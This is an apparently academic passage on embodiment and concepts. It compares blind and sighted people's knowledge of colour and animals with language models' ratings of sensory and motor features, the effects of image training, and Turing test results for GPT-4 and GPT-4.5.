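Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings, but knowing that an animal is a mammal hardly narrows down its colour. The participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Most land mammals have fur, and half of the blind participants said that hippos do, while 30 per cent said that elephants do. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most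 different shape, most sighted people picked the parrot and most blind people picked the giraffe. Inference was occasionally more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, whereas three quarters of the sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

Blind participants also missed size differences within a group of animals. Fifteen of the 20 ranked elephants above rhinos, compared with 19 of the 20 sighted participants, but only the sighted participants consistently ranked bears above cows.

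Two other explanations of the colour result remain open. One comes from Locke, who thought a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, because touch had already taught them about shapes, but had nothing to connect a colour word to. Kim and colleagues could not rule this out. The other is that people seldom mention the colours of animals, since their listeners can usually see them. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) replied to the study with an analysis of large collections of text, arguing that sighted people's language is little help in learning what colour animals typically are. If they are right, the result shows more about what people choose to mention than about what words can convey. This second explanation fits the case of Kelli, a blind four-year-old in an older study, who knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green, presumably because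 people around her talked about these things.

### Knowing how colour works

In 2021 Bedny's group tried to separate knowledge of the colours of particular objects from an understanding of colour in general. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the experiments, which involved 20 blind and 19 sighted adults. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for a banana, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour, and thought that two books might well differ. The participants also imagined an island whose people used green gems for power and a yellow device for spraying chemicals in the home, and guessed whether the next gem or device would be the same colour. The researchers had made these objects up, so nobody could have memorised the answers, yet blind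 and sighted people answered in much the same way.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind and sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. The estimates of 19 blind adults had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for a second sighted group. Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to objects that benefit from them. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and colours grab a child's attention. The blind group's estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with separate ratings of how useful colour would be to each object.

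Blind people therefore understand why things have their colours better than they know what those colours are. This supports Collins's view that someone can learn from conversation about an experience they cannot have. But blind people do not learn from words alone. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports an experiment in which blind and sighted people silently acted out the meanings of words. Blind people gestured as often as sighted people for things they could pick up, but less often for animals and for objects too big to handle. Another study from Bedny's group, *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues, 2025), found that the two groups differed more in how they judged the similarity of birds, such as crows and doves, than of places, such as swamps and bays. So the differences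 are largest for things blind people cannot easily touch. Blind people use their bodily experience to understand what they hear, as Selinger said of everyone in Collins's imitation games, so their results cannot show what someone without a body would learn.

### Early tests of models

A model trained only on text seems to meet that objection. In the first experiments, researchers looked for evidence that such models had learned about colour and space.

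*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared language models' vectors for colour names with a standard map of colours, in which the distance between two points corresponds to how different the colours look to people. The distances between the vectors matched the distances on the map much better than chance, and better for warm colours than for cool ones. The team did not expect a perfect match, since people use colour words for much more than describing what they see.

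*Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) reports a larger test of this result, with nearly a million colour descriptions. The match held for plain one-word names but dropped considerably for subjective or abstract descriptions, which are closer to how people often talk about colour.

A model can also learn the correct relations between colours without knowing the colours themselves. If every colour were swapped for its opposite, the relations would stay the same, and a model that had learned only those could not detect the change. Kirsh's angel had the same difficulty with "supports". In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, computer scientists at Brown University, tested how much it would take to overcome this difficulty. They drew small grids in text characters, labelled a few with words such as "left", and asked models to label new grids, including some that called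 for a word they had not demonstrated, such as "right". They did the same with colours, using numerical codes. Smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 often generalised from the few examples to the other words in the set.

This was a promising sign for people who think text provides most of what a mind needs. GPT-3 had learned from text how the directions are arranged, and a handful of examples let it connect them to the grid. Harnad's estimate that one per cent of dictionary words could ground the rest follows the same logic. However, a grid made of characters is still text, so the experiment shows how easily a model can connect one set of symbols to another, and only suggests that it could connect them to a room as easily.

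### A flower on eighteen scales

The largest comparison of people and models is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). Xu, Peng and colleagues had four models rate 4,442 English words that large numbers of people had already rated. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and an early Gemini.

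People rated words such as "flower" on 18 scales. Seven were general, including how good or bad a flower is, how exciting or calming, how large, and how easy to picture. Six measured how much people experience a flower through each of the senses, including sensations inside the body. Five measured how much they experience it through actions of the legs, the hands and arms, the mouth, the rest of the head, and the torso.

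A model could learn from text that flowers are pleasant, because people write about them in connection with weddings, gifts and apologies. Plenty of people also mention their scent, but a rater has to decide how strong it is compared with that of bread or petrol, and most people would do this from memory. Gardeners know what the torso does around flowers, but hardly anyone has written about it. The results for "flower" followed this order. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), found that two models came close to people's ratings of the word on the general scales but differed significantly from them on the senses and movements.

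The team measured how similarly people and each model ranked all the words on each scale, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. GPT-3.5 scored 0.90 and GPT-4 scored 0.93 on how good or bad a thing is. They scored 0.38 and 0.58 on actions of the foot and leg.

People disagree with one another, so the researchers also checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed among themselves.

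| Scales | Cases in which a model did no worse than another person (all four models) | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General (7) | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses (6) | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movements (5) | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Xu and colleagues read this as evidence that language alone gives a model a poor grasp of the sensory and bodily side of concepts, especially movement. The pattern is what Dreyfus would have expected, but the differences between the models matter as much. Of the four models, only GPT-4 had any successes on the senses and movements. On smell, GPT-3.5 fell short of the agreement between people by 2.26 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.30, although neither model had ever smelled anything. GPT-4's largest remaining gap was on hearing.

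The researchers offered two explanations for the difficulty with movement. People may write about movement less often, or knowledge of it may depend more on having moved. If the problem is too little text, a larger or better model should learn more from what there is and narrow the gap. If moving is essential, the gap should stay about the same. GPT-4's results favour the first explanation, though two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and even GPT-4 did worse on movement than on the general scales.

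The researchers also had to change the instructions, which originally asked people how far they themselves experienced each thing. Given these instructions, the models kept replying that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked them how far "human beings" experience it. The models were therefore describing other people's experience, whereas the people had described their own. Collins's fluent outsider could describe other people's experience well, and the ratings are good evidence about that sort of knowledge, but much weaker evidence about whether the models have the concept of a flower as a gardener does.

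The study has other limits. It used only English words. The models are now old, and companies have published little about how they trained them. The team tested one newer model, DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4.

Researchers have since tested more models by asking them to list the features of a concept such as freedom, instead of rating a word. Psychologists have used such lists from people to argue that we understand even abstract ideas partly through situations and feelings. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two of these experiments on 21 models, including leading ones, and reports a large and consistent difference from people. This is surprising because, in the rating tests, models did best on the scales least related to the body. The results probably differ because a rating scale specifies what to consider, whereas a list shows what a model brings up unprompted. A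 model may have learned that people feel freedom in the chest and still not mention it. In two smaller models, the researchers also found internal features related to the senses, inner states and social life, so at least some of this information was present.

### Adding pictures

If training on text alone leaves gaps, training on images as well should fill some of them. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-4 and Gemini, which they classed as trained on both text and images, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which they classed as trained on text alone. As they expected, the models trained on images had the largest advantage on scales that correlate with sight in people's ratings. On how easy a thing is to picture, for example, agreement with people rose from 0.26 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. How closely a scale was related to sight explained about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement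 over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM.

This does not isolate the effect of pictures, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, and the team acknowledged that it lacked the details to separate them. There are three further reasons for doubt:

- DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone. If it performs about as well as GPT-4 on these scales, then pictures were not necessary for GPT-4's results.
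- GPT-4 also gained a great deal on smell and taste, which pictures do not record.
- Hauptman and colleagues described GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text. They used the version dated 13 June 2023, and Xu's team had collected its GPT-4 ratings in the two weeks before. The two teams classed nearly the same product in opposite ways, and outsiders cannot easily settle which was right.

A cleaner method is to compare models that differ only in whether they have seen images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) compared models trained on images and text with their text-only counterparts. One task tested whether the models could distinguish contrasting sensory words. Most scored between 50 and 70 per cent, and the models trained on images did no better than the text-only ones, and sometimes did worse. The best score, 72 per cent, came from BERT, a small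 text-only model from 2018. Most of the models were notably weaker on words about sight than on words about the other senses, so training on images doesn't seem to automatically improve what a model learns about such words.

Augustine wrote that he learned to speak by noticing what his elders named. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026), the smallest and most controlled of these experiments, imitated this with a model trained on about as much language as a child hears. A model's word vectors normally start as random numbers, but here the words that label things in pictures started with numbers that a separate vision network had computed from those parts of the pictures. The model then learned from text only, and the researcher compared it with a matching model that had started from random numbers. Scores on a test of knowledge about the properties of objects improved in every version of the experiment,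 but this was an exception among the tests.

This result is interesting because of the model's size. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. A child learns from far less language, and one reason may be that seeing and handling things makes each sentence more informative. The acquisition claim could hold in a weaker form, in which a body is not necessary for learning but reduces the amount of language needed. The experiment gives some support to this weaker claim for knowledge about objects, but not for language in general.

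Images are also a small part of what a body provides. If models rate movement words differently from people because they have never moved, recordings from robots should help more than photographs. RT-2 showed that data from the web can help a robot, but it did not show whether training a model on a robot arm's movements would bring its ratings of "push" or "kneel" closer to people's.

### Passing the Turing test

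The experiments so far compare answers on particular subjects, whereas a judge in Turing's test can ask about anything. Collins and Dreyfus thought the test ought to expose a machine's lack of human life. Collins expected any machine without a social life to fail. In the exchange between Selinger, Collins and Dreyfus, Dreyfus maintained that full understanding depends on bodily engagement. If he is right, and if understanding shows in conversation, a judge should also be able to identify a machine that has never had a body.

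Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run the Turing test several times. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked by text for five minutes with one hidden partner and then decided whether it was a person. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. They judged real people to be people 67 per cent of the time, and took ELIZA, the therapist program from the 1960s, for a person 22 per cent of the time.

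The experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) was harder and closer to Turing's own design. Each judge talked with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The judges were university students and people recruited online. If they could not tell the two apart, they would pick the machine as the person half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular sort of person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time, which was not reliably different from half. They picked GPT-4o, which had no such character to play, 21 per cent of the time, and ELIZA 23 per cent.

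These results refute the prediction that a machine without a body will give itself away in any ordinary conversation. Turing had expected that by about 2000 a machine would fool judges 30 per cent of the time after five minutes, and GPT-4.5 did much better than that. The result matters most to the debate over embodiment because judges often made small talk, asking what the other party had been doing, and a machine can't answer that truthfully and still win. GPT-4.5 had to make up experiences that require a body, such as a tiring day, and the judges believed it. It could do this because the text it learned from contains enough about how people with bodies talk.

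The test is a poor measure of understanding. Without a character to play, GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of the time, although it was the same model with the same knowledge. The instructions changed its manner, and the judges apparently responded mostly to that. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that GPT-4.5 understood less when it lost or more when it won. A score well above half is also odd, because a perfect imitation of people would not seem more human than people do. ELIZA's narrow lead over GPT-4o suggests that judges had a mistaken idea of what a machine sounds like. By 2025 many people probably expected a computer to be fluent and helpful, and ELIZA is neither.

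Collins could fairly say that this was not the well-designed test he had in mind, because the judges had only five minutes to chat, whereas physicists used technical questions to judge his own attempt to pass as one of them. But a defender can call any test that a machine passes badly designed, so it would be better to specify the test in advance. Dreyfus's example of surgery suggests one, in which surgeons spend hours questioning a hidden surgeon and a hidden model about wounds and cuts that no textbook describes. If the model passed, it would be hard to say what the engagement it lacks contributes to conversation. If it failed, the cause might be too little time among surgeons, as Collins would say, and not the lack of hands, so researchers would also have to test a person who had talked with surgeons for years without operating.

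### Whose experience the text records

All the models in these experiments learned from words that people with bodies had written. Lupyan and colleagues (2026) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that this explains why learning from language works so well. They see a language as a set of abstractions that many generations have produced and refined, so anyone or anything that learns it well enough also acquires a compressed model of the world. A child doesn't have to discover that whales and dolphins belong together, since the adults' vocabulary already groups them. Blind participants in Bedny's experiments used such groupings to infer that ostriches have feathers.

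This explanation limits what the experiments can show about bodies. They bear most directly on the acquisition claim, because the models learned without a body and still matched people on many scales, including some that concern the senses. They also support the part of the collective claim about individual learners, but they can't test the part about communities, and neither can the successes in speech and translation. They are weak evidence against the general claim, because its defenders can say that people did the sensing and acting and the models learned from the results.

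Researchers could remove every passage about smell from a model's training text, train it again, and ask it to rate "flower", "bread" and "petrol" for smell. If the ratings stayed about the same, the model would be inferring them from other facts, as blind people infer that birds have feathers. If they became much worse, the original model had been relying on descriptions by people who can smell. A test of the general claim would have to leave out human language altogether, and the machines would have to develop their own words for something other than a game with fixed rules.
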